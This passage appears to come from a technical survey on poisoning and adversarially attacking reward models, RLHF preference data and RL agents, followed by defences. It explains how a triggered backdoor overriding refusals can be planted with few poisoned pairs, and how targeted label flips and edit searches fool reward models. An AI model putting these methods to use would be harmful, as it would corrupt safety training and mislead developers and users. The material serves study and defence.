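The description "near-constant" is fair but imprecise. The full pretraining runs tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so they place each model's threshold between 100 and 250. The threshold could differ twofold between models without being detected, but that would be small compared with the more than 20-fold difference in clean data. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. None of these experiments poisoned preference labels, and the pretraining backdoors produced gibberish or a change of language, not a subtle change in judgement.

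### Why a trigger can be cheap

The refusal example suggests how both results can be true. An attacker who wants to change how the model answers all harmful requests has to outweigh every clean pair in the dataset, but if the change applies only when a rare phrase appears, there may be no clean pairs that contradict it.

Suppose there is a second feature, which is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and the answer complies, and 0 otherwise. No clean prompt contains the trigger, so the two answers in every clean pair have the same value for this feature, and the clean data exert no pull on its weight $t$. Only the regularising term resists. Let $w$ be the weight on refusing, which the clean data hold at about $\ln 9 = 2.2$. If the attacker adds $k$ pairs in which the trigger is present and the false label favours compliance, $t$ settles where

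$$k\,\sigma\big(-(t-w)\big) = \lambda t$$

For the model to comply 90% of the time when it sees the trigger, $t - w$ must be 2.2, so $t$ is 4.4 and the left-hand side is $0.1k$. With $\lambda = 1$, this gives $k = 44$. The number of clean pairs does not appear in the equation.

| Attacker's goal | Method | 10,000 clean pairs | 1,000,000 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only half the time | flip labels | 4,000 | 400,000 |
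| Refuse only half the time | add pairs | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Comply 90% of the time | flip labels | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Comply 90% of the time | add pairs | 80,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Comply 90% of the time when the trigger is present, otherwise refuse as before | flip labels | impossible | impossible |
| Comply 90% of the time when the trigger is present, otherwise refuse as before | add pairs | 44 | 44 |

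Nika and colleagues' formula for an attacker who writes the whole dataset behaves in the same way. With no clean data to overcome, the amount of poisoned data needed depends on the regularising term and the target. The same applies along the trigger feature, where even a million clean pairs give the attacker effectively nothing to overcome.

An attacker who can only flip labels cannot plant this backdoor, because no existing pair contains the trigger. Each vector $v_i$ is therefore zero along the trigger feature, so no sum of these vectors can change that feature's weight. The attacker would need to edit prompts, add pairs, or pick a trigger phrase that some prompts already contain.

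If the trigger phrase occurs in clean data, the number of pairs the attacker must add again grows with the size of the dataset. If 1% of the clean prompts contain the phrase and raters judged those pairs like the others, the attacker needs about 840 added pairs for a dataset of 10,000 and about 80,000 for a dataset of a million. On this account, a rare trigger requires fewer added pairs because few or no clean pairs contain it.

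Some of what Souly and colleagues observed fits this explanation. In their fine-tuning experiments, the only clean data they varied was harmless instructions, which have no bearing on whether to comply with a harmful request. They always used as many examples of refusal as poisoned examples. The linear model predicts that adding harmless instructions would make little difference, so the result supports it, but only weakly because the test was easy to pass.

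Another of their observations fits less well. When they continued to train a poisoned Pythia model on clean text alone, the attack's success rate slowly fell. If the trigger had its own weight and clean text produced no gradient on it, only the regularising term could have reduced that weight. The decline may mean that the trigger shares weights with ordinary language in a real network, so training on clean text changes them slightly.

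The linear model therefore shows that the number of poisoned pairs needed can stay constant for a backdoor while growing for a general change. It does not prove that large networks work this way, because it fixes the features in advance and gives the trigger its own feature, whereas a network learns its features during training and could represent the trigger in many ways. The number 44 also depends on the choice of $\lambda = 1$. Without the regularising term, a single poisoned pair would be enough if training went on forever, and the real threshold would depend on the number of training steps. The model also has no counterpart to the number of parameters, so it cannot explain why a network with 13 billion parameters needs about as many poisoned documents as one with 600 million. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount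 of clean data.

One could test the explanation by varying how many clean documents contain the trigger. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the number of these clean documents, and not with the size of the rest of the corpus.

### Measured effects on reward models and policies

Experiments have reported successful attacks that corrupt only a small percentage of the preference data, including two cited in *SAFER* (Shi, Xie et al., 2026). *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) reports an attack that achieved its goal by flipping about 0.3% of the labels in the most favourable case. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs corrupted a model trained with DPO.

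Even with these figures, the number of label flips an attack needs may still grow in proportion to the data. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 pairs in the refusal example concern one topic, and the model has a separate weight for refusing on that topic. The attacker can make the model undecided on that topic with 40 flips, which is 0.4% of all the labels but 40% of the labels on the topic. With ten times as much data of the same kind, the attack would take 400 flips, and the percentages would stay the same. A small share of all the labels can therefore be a large share of the relevant ones, just as corrupting 1% of all rewards can falsify every reward for a rarely chosen action. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which a training platform finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels.

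Random flips are much weaker. If 10% of all the labels in the refusal example flip at random, the model's refusal rate falls from 90% to 82%, and it reaches 50% only when half the labels flip. Results on random labelling errors are therefore weak evidence of how a system would cope with an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

Shi and colleagues show how precise the selection can be. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the clean models scored 92.3 and 94.9 for safety and about 89 for chat. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into interpretable components. They identified 32 components related to safety, such as one that responds to explicit or discriminatory content, and used them to rank the pairs by how strongly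 each pair taught the model to prefer safe answers.

Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models. The safety score fell substantially while the chat score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general chat ability would not have noticed the damage. In the log-linear model, the highest-ranked pairs are those whose vectors point in the direction the attacker wants and have little effect in other directions. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also flipped the labels of random pairs and of pairs chosen by the difference in reward between the two answers, a method from Pathmanathan and colleagues.

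Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, review two studies that traced the effect of poisoned preference data on the tuned language model. In the RankPoison attack, a malicious annotator flips labels so that the reward model scores longer answers higher. The language model trained on that reward wrote noticeably longer answers without losing much of its alignment on other prompts. In another version, the model wrote longer answers only when the prompt began with a trigger word.

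The other study, *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), tested many models on two kinds of triggered attack. One makes the model mention particular content, such as a brand or a politician, and the other makes it worse in one respect, such as helpfulness. *PoisonBench* reports a log-linear relationship between the attack's effect and the share of poisoned data, so a small increase in the share could cause a disproportionately large change in behaviour. The models also responded to variations of the trigger that had not appeared in training.

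That finding contrasts with Souly and colleagues' experiments, where the backdoors were precise and similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect. In the linear model, a variation works if it shares features with the original trigger. A developer can't predict from either result how an unknown trigger in another model will behave. Searching for one exact phrase could miss a precise backdoor, while a backdoor that generalises can be discovered through more phrases but can also go off by accident.

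A trigger can be a dialect rather than a strange phrase. Abbas and colleagues paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers and added them to instruction data, which contain prompts and example answers but no preference labels. When poisoned examples made up just 1% of the data, a 1-billion-parameter model gave markedly more toxic answers to prompts in that dialect. Its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little, so testing only in the standard dialect would have missed most of the effect.

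## Perturbing the inputs of a finished reward or value model

An attacker without access to the training data can still change the finished model's inputs, for instance by rewording an answer or disturbing a sensor. The model's weights stay fixed, so the damage depends on how sensitive its output is to changes in its input. In RLHF, the policy being trained can exploit the same sensitivity without an attacker.

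### How far a small input change moves a score

Let $f(x)$ be the score that a model gives to an input $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient, the list of slopes of $f$ with respect to each part of the input. A small change δ moves the score by about $g^\top\delta$. If the budget limits the $L_p$ size of δ to ε, the largest possible movement is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} g^\top\delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

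The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. Under an L∞ bound, the attacker moves every input by the full ε, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit, so the absolute slopes add up to the L1 norm of the gradient. Under an L1 bound, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the input with the steepest slope. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the best L2 attack moves the input vector along the gradient.

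Suppose a linear reward has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. If an attacker raises every input by 0.01, the score rises by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this turns an even preference into a 73% preference.

| Budget on the input change | Norm of the gradient that applies | Its value here | Budget needed to move the score by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | 100 | 0.01 |
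| L2 | L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | L∞ | 0.01 | 100 |

Random noise changes the score far less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.01. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

The formula is exact for a linear score, but a neural network's slopes vary from point to point. For example, a model with one input might have the score $\max(0,\ 100(x - 0.005))$. At $x = 0$ the slope is zero, so a linear estimate based on the gradient predicts no change, yet raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the score to 0.5. An attack that follows the gradient from $x = 0$ would never find this change.

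To rule out every change within the budget, a developer needs a limit on the slope everywhere. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'$$

so no change of size ε can move the score by more than $L\varepsilon$. For the linear reward, $L$ is 100 in the L∞ norm and the bound is exact. For the one-input model, $L$ is also 100, and the bound at ε = 0.01 is 1, twice the true change. If each of an agent's Q-values has the constant $L$, its preferred action keeps its place whenever it leads the runner-up by more than $2L\varepsilon$.

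The Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to calculate. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper limit, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, even if no change to a real input doubles at every layer.

### When only the observation is false

An agent that misreads one input can take a bad action and end up in a worse state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) models this with the state-adversarial MDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The adversary picks an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$ and the agent acts on it, but the reward and the next state still depend on $s$. For example, a car with a false GPS reading steers as if it were somewhere else, but whether it hits a wall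 depends on where it really is.

In the two-state example, this adversary is powerless. The best policy stays in both states, so it acts the same way whatever it observes.

Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the adversary can reduce the agent's return to zero. Each state has two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The action rewarded in the first state is the wrong one in the other two. With γ = 0.99, an agent that sees the true state and chooses correctly gets a return of 100. If the adversary can show this agent any of the three states, it can make the agent choose the wrong action every time, for a return of 0. An agent that chooses at random gets an expected return of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores what it sees.

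The same example has no policy that is best in every state. To guarantee 100 from the second state, an agent must take the action rewarded there, regardless of what it observes. That policy earns 0 from the first state, where choosing at random would earn 50. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state.

The worst adversary against a fixed policy π is easier to find. Its value function satisfies

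$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

In each state, the adversary picks the observation that leads to the lowest combined immediate reward and future value. The right-hand side is a contraction, like the ordinary Bellman equation, so applying it repeatedly to any starting guess converges to $\tilde V$. This gives the exact worst case when the states fit in a small table. A robot with continuous sensors has too many states to list, so researchers approximate the worst adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the adversary by reinforcement learning and training the agent.

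### Smooth policies and misleading value estimates

If a policy barely changes its behaviour when the observation changes, the adversary has little to work with. Zhang and colleagues prove that in every state

$$V^\pi(s) - \tilde V(s) \;\le\; 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \cdot \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If the policy is Lipschitz in this distance with constant $L$, a budget of ε keeps the last factor below $L\varepsilon$.

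With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front is 19,802, so the bound is informative only if no false observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about 0.5%. Shifts that small can still do harm. As in the earlier example of altered transition probabilities, a 0.5% chance per step of entering a state with no reward and no exit reduces the agent's expected return from 100 to 67, a loss of 33, while the bound allows a loss of 99. For a deterministic policy, the distance is always 0 or 1, so the bound is either zero or too large to be useful.

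When an attacker changes an agent's observation from $s$ to $\hat s$, the agent takes the action $\pi(\hat s)$ but is still in $s$, so the harm depends on the value of taking that action in $s$. Researchers often have access to the agent's value network and can easily search for the observation with the lowest estimated value, but this minimizes $V(\hat s)$, the value of being in $\hat s$. Suppose a robot walks right along a corridor towards a goal. If a false reading puts it further from the goal, its value estimate drops, but it keeps walking right and loses nothing. Near a staircase, a false reading that leaves the value estimate unchanged could send it over the edge.

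Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on simulated walking robots trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm. Each attack could change any normalised sensor reading by at most ε. One searched for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat s)$, and another searched for the observation that changed the robot's action most, without using a value function. The last, called Robust Sarsa, trained a separate Q-function for the finished policy and used it to find observations that lead to bad actions.

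| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Lowest $V(\hat s)$ | Largest change in action | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

For Walker2d, the attack on the value estimate did less damage than random noise, so a developer who had tried only that attack would have thought the robot was safe. But the Robust Sarsa attack cut the return by 80% within the same perturbation budget.

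Much smaller budgets are enough on images. With a change of 1/255 per pixel, an attack on a standard deep Q-network turned a perfect 21–0 win in Pong into a 0–21 loss. Zhang and colleagues then trained agents with a penalty on how far the ranking of actions could change inside the ball. One version kept its perfect Pong score, and they could certify that no perturbation within the budget would change any action it took. In another game, RoadRunner, they could certify only 47.5% of the actions, although the attacks they tried did not lower the score. If even one action lacks a certificate, the other certificates guarantee little about the total return, because they don't bound what follows from that action.

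### Attacks that raise the reward

A fall in reward can alert the operator, so some attackers would prefer not to cause one. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies agents with two scores, a reward for the task and a cost for breaking safety rules. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a threshold. In many tasks, it would earn more by breaking the rules, as when a delivery robot speeds to arrive sooner.

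In tasks with a cost threshold, an attacker can make the agent unsafe by increasing its reward. The best safe policy earns the most reward possible without exceeding the threshold, so if false observations make the agent earn more, its cost must exceed the threshold. Liu and colleagues therefore tested one attack that maximises the agent's reward and another that maximises its cost directly.

Simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots were trained either to move fast while staying below a speed limit or to circle inside a boundary. The table gives the average results per episode for the reward-maximising attack.

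| Task | ε | Reward before | Reward under attack | Cost before | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.05 | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, run | 0.025 | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 0.025 | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circle | 0.05 | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circle | 0.025 | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 0.025 | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

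In four of the six tasks, an operator watching only the reward would have seen an improvement. The attack was less stealthy in the other two, probably because it relies on an estimated Q-function and cannot always steer the agent to the more rewarding unsafe behaviour.

An attack that changes the robot's action as much as possible often lowers the reward without raising the cost, because a stumbling robot does not go too fast. Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty protected unevenly against danger. It cut the car's cost under the reward-maximising attack from 184 to 12, but left the running four-legged robot's cost at about 120.

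Liu and colleagues also prove bounds on the cost for smooth policies. If the attacker falsifies a single observation, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $C_m$ is the largest cost per step and $p_s$ the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. They conclude from the $p_s$ term that an agent should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the formula hardly supports it. With γ = 0.99 and $C_m = 1$, the second term is 99 and the first is at most 1. For attacks on a whole episode, $L = 1$ and ε = 0.05 give a bound above 20,000, when no policy can have a discounted cost above 100.

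### Why a norm ball fits text badly

An attacker can change pixels and sensor readings by small amounts, but a text reward model reads tokens, which are discrete. The model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and one can bound the L2 norm of a perturbation to these vectors. But most points within that bound match no token, so no attacker could type them. Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. "Increase" and "decrease" can have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences.

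Counting edits avoids the impossible texts, but the number of edits is a poor guide to how much the score should change. The sentences "these medicines are safe together" and "these medicines are not safe together" differ by one word, and an accurate reward model has to score them very differently. Unlike the correct label of an image, the correct score of a text can jump after a single small change, so a reward model with a small Lipschitz constant in edits would be a bad one. A paraphrase, on the other hand, can replace every word and still deserve the same score.

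| Budget | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | number of characters, words or tokens changed | a typo and an added "not" both count as one edit |
| Embedding distance | L2 distance between token vectors | most points in the ball are not text, and near is not the same as alike |
| Meaning-preserving rewrites | which transformations the attacker may use | someone has to decide whether the meaning survived |

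Rewrites of the input come closest to the original idea of a change that should not affect the model's output. Proving anything about them is hard because a list of permitted transformations has no norm or gradient.

### Rewrites that should not change the ranking

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the questions and answers in RewardBench. Some add quotation marks or spaces around punctuation, some paraphrase the text or add typos, and some target particular subjects such as code. Because a change can make an answer uglier without changing its content, the researchers usually altered both answers in a pair the same way, then checked whether the model still preferred the right one.

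All ten leading models tested became less accurate, in some cases worse than guessing. Seven of them give each answer a numerical score. The other three are language models that read both answers and name the better one, and their accuracy dropped by similar amounts. The most accurate of the seven scoring models lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, correct solutions always state the final answer in one format and wrong solutions in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had relied partly on the format to recognise correct solutions.

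The drops caused by swapped formats and extra spaces are clearer evidence of a flaw in the model than some of the others. Some transformations put typos in half of the words or encode the prompt by shifting every letter, and a model that does worse on those may have failed to parse the text. Others, such as word deletion, can change the meaning. Wu and colleagues guarded against this for three of the transformations by requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 between sentence embeddings, but that measure has the weakness described above.

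To reduce the problem, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty of

$$\alpha\,\big(RM(x,y) - RM(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $RM(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of the answer and α sets the weight. On difficult chat questions, the transformations cost an ordinary model 16.6 percentage points of accuracy and the penalised model 8.7. The penalised model started from a lower accuracy, 66.4% against 70.6%, but finished higher on the transformed questions. It also helped on transformations quite unlike paraphrase. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the penalised model's choices in up to 59% of cases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same transformations to compare other training methods.

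### Searching for the harmful edits

The transformations in *reWordBench* are fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can try many edits and keep those that work. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran such searches against reward models with 3 billion parameters. They used 100 prompts for which every model ranked one good answer above three bad ones. The attacker then edited a bad answer until it outscored the good one or 512 steps had passed, testing up to 256 candidates per step.

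They compared three sources of edits. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps choose new tokens using the model's gradients, so they need access to its weights. Plausible swaps use words that a second language model suggests to fit the context. In a separate test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted any rise in the answer's score as a failure.

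The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed search counts as 512 steps. Each row is a different way of training the reward model.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.3% |
| With paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) | 2.2% |
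| With an L2 ball on embeddings | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 2.0% |
| With inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% |

The combined method trains on simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, embedding changes and inserted sentences. It nearly triples the steps the first two attacks need, but plausible swaps still succeed almost every time. Protection within one budget gives limited protection within another. As Tamber and colleagues enlarged the embedding ball in training, resistance rose clearly for simple edits and only a little for plausible swaps, and it did not improve consistently for inserted sentences. A developer therefore could not reliably infer from an L2 certificate on embeddings how well a model resists the attacks that real text allows.

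The weak result for paraphrases seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that training on paraphrases helped with many other changes. The tests probably explain the difference. Avoiding mistakes on a fixed list of transformations is much easier than resisting a search that can examine over 100,000 candidates and succeeds if it finds one mistake. Wu and colleagues also expected attacks tailored to a model to cause larger drops.

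An attack with a 97% success rate may still require large changes to the text. After dozens of word swaps, an answer may say something quite different, and occasionally it may deserve its higher score. Tamber and colleagues allow for that possibility in their tests of single swaps. A low success rate can result from too limited a search for attacks. In a test on a search model, adversarial training looked much more effective with a smaller attack search than with a larger one.

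Better training data and larger models do not necessarily improve robustness. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three strong reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million preference pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool with edits, while attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as model size increased.

### Attacks with no distance limit

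A policy in RLHF doesn't start from a bad answer and make small edits. It can write anything. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, accordingly drop the distance limit and train a language model to write answers that a target reward model $R_1$ overrates. To recognise bad answers without asking people, they use a second reward model, $R_2$. The attacking model earns

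$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as $R_1$ scores the answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. The weight λ is well above 1, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model rates very poorly. The threshold on $R_1$ is essential. Without it, the attack never succeeded in a simulated test, presumably because the attacker then concentrated on answers that both models disliked.

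Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four human raters compared the answers produced by the attacks with answers that the target model had scored lower. An attack counted as successful if the raters preferred the lower-scored answer.

| Target reward model | Synonym swaps | Policy trained too long | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
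| Skywork, 27 billion | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The flaws differed between models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest did not penalize missing punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others. In the simulated test, rewriting answers in a different style never succeeded, which fits the idea that such rewrites rarely change an answer's quality enough to create a real mistake.

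The middle column shows results for an ordinary policy trained for three times the number of steps that gives the best results. This policy found such flaws much less often than the trained attacker did, and many of its answers were good apart from oddities such as too much formatting. Worst-case attacks therefore overstate how quickly ordinary training goes wrong, but they reveal errors that longer or stronger optimisation could reach.

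For the 70-billion-parameter model, human raters confirmed 83% of the attacks, while the language-model judges DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B confirmed 71% and 24%, respectively. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the answers that fooled the reward model may also have fooled the judges. An evaluation that relies on a single model judge could therefore miss most of a reward model's failures.

### Effects on later policy training

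Both groups retrained reward models using the attacks they found, then trained language models against the new reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 training pairs in which an ordinary answer beats an adversarial one, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. In the simulated test, the policy's peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

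Tamber and colleagues trained language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on their combined reward models. These policies drifted less from the reference model, in KL divergence, than policies trained on a standard reward model. When a language model judged the outputs, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the medium-strength version won 46% of comparisons and lost 40% to 43%, depending on the weight of the KL penalty, and the rest were ties. This advantage is small but statistically significant. Higher accuracy alone does not explain it, because a more strongly trained reward model had a worse loss on ordinary preference data but produced policies about as good.

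These gains are limited to the kinds of error that the attackers found. Bukharin and colleagues' method misses any bad answer that both of its reward models score highly. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs also made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another.

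## Defences and what they guarantee

A defender sees only the rewards that reach the learner, so any guarantee about true reward depends on an assumption about how an attacker could have changed them. Some defences assume that the perturbation lies within a norm ball and account for every perturbation inside it. Others assume that the attacker has a particular goal, can alter only a few data points, or resembles the attackers used in training.

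### The best policy for the worst reward

Suppose the learner observes rewards $\tilde R$ and assumes that the true rewards are within a distance Δ of them in some $L_p$ norm. Robust optimisation picks the policy with the highest guaranteed return, meaning its return under the worst rewards in the ball. A policy's return is the sum over all state-action pairs of reward times occupancy, where the occupancy $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted expected number of visits. It is linear in the rewards, and the occupancies are its slopes. The dual-norm formula for perturbed inputs therefore applies here too:

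$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \Delta} \langle d^\pi, \tilde R + \delta\rangle = \langle d^\pi, \tilde R\rangle - \Delta\,\|d^\pi\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The worst-case loss is Δ times the dual norm of the occupancy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, any policy's occupancies sum to 10. The table gives the loss at Δ = 0.1 for a policy that visits only one state-action pair and for a policy that divides its visits equally among four.

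| Budget on the rewards | Norm of the occupancy | Loss, one pair | Loss, four equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | L2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| L1 | L∞ | 1 | 0.25 |

Under an L∞ budget, every policy loses exactly $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its return in the worst case. The ranking of policies stays the same, so a robust learner picks the same policy as a learner that ignores the perturbation. The same guaranteed return applies to both.

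A learner can do better against an L∞ budget by minimising its worst-case regret instead. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, two actions appear to give 0.50 each, but the true rewards may be 0.51 and 0.49 in either order. A learner that always takes the same action risks a regret of 2, while one that chooses at random each time has a regret of at most 1. Robust optimisation gives no reason to choose at random here, because the ball also contains the case where both rewards are 0.49 and every policy earns 49.

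Knowing the valid range of rewards can help even more. In the earlier example, an agent stopped walking to a goal 100 steps away because an attacker had added 0.01 to the reward for waiting. If the agent knows that true rewards are never negative and that Δ is 0.01, the lowest possible true reward is 0 for waiting and 0.99 for reaching the goal. If it plans with these values, it walks to the goal and loses no reward to the attack.

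An L2 budget favours policies that spread their visits across actions. Suppose a single state has four actions with observed rewards of 1, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.96, and again γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1. Always taking the first action has an apparent return of 10 and a guaranteed return of 9. Dividing visits equally has an apparent return of 9.7 and a guaranteed return of 9.2. This defence lowers the return by 0.3 if nobody has attacked. It also does worse if the defender has picked the wrong norm, because an attacker who can lower all four rewards by 0.1 reduces the return to 9 for the single-action policy and 8.7 for the equal split.

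An L2 budget shared by all states also complicates planning. The penalty on one state depends on how often the agent visits the others, so the Bellman equation no longer applies. The problem is still convex in the occupancies, so a solver can handle small environments with known transitions. If each state has its own budget of Δ, the penalty per visit is Δ times the dual norm of the action probabilities in that state, and a modified Bellman equation works again.

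### Entropy and KL penalties

These calculations turn robustness into a penalty on the policy. Conversely, some penalties that developers already use for other reasons protect against particular changes in reward. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step, equal to a weight α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) argues for this bonus on the grounds that random behaviour is harder to exploit. For example, a player who always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to anyone who notices. The paper shows that the method is equivalent to a game in which an adversary picks the reward function.

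Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe the set of rewards available to the adversary. They assume that the rewards are finite and the policy gives every action a positive probability. For a single decision with α = 1, let $x(a)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action $a$. The set contains all changes with

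$$\log \sum_a e^{x(a)} \le \varepsilon$$

The most harmful choice is $x(a) = \log \pi(a) + \varepsilon$, which lowers the expected reward by ε minus the policy's entropy. The worst-case reward is therefore the expected reward plus the entropy, minus ε. The theorem states that equality holds for some positive ε, but by this calculation its two sides are equal only at ε = 0. The difference doesn't affect which policy is best, because a larger ε lowers the worst case of every policy by the same amount.

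At ε = 0, the adversary has to raise every reward, so the guarantee does not cover the original rewards. With two actions, it covers them once ε reaches log 2, or about 0.69. At that ε, the adversary can lower one reward by up to 0.69, but only by raising the other by more. Against a policy that takes its preferred action 90% of the time, the worst change lowers the reward for that action by 0.59 and raises the other by 1.61, for an expected loss of 0.37. A policy that always takes the same action can lose up to 0.69, and one that takes each action half the time loses nothing.

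This set is quite unlike a norm ball. It excludes lowering both rewards by 0.1, which an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows. Over several steps, the limit applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in some states and small ones in others.

The amounts scale with α, so more protection requires more random behaviour. At α = 1, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.1 takes the better one only 52% of the time. The protection also depends on deploying the random policy. Eysenbach and Levine point out that many papers train with the entropy bonus but then evaluate the corresponding deterministic policy.

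Training with entropy can also protect against changes in the environment. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. The policy trained with entropy had learned many routes and often got round the obstacle, while the ordinary policy almost always hit it. The theorem for such changes gives only a lower bound on the worst case. It also requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which can be hard to compute without a model of the environment.

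The KL penalty in RLHF works like the entropy bonus, with the reference model in place of uniformly random choice. Let $x(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer $y$. For any policy π,

$$\text{true reward} \;\ge\; \text{learned reward} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{x(y)/\beta}\big]$$

RLHF maximises the first two terms on the right. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so RLHF finds the policy with the best guarantee if that term is all a developer knows about the errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, one of which the reward model badly overrates, the trained policies have the following guarantees.

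| β | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.435 |
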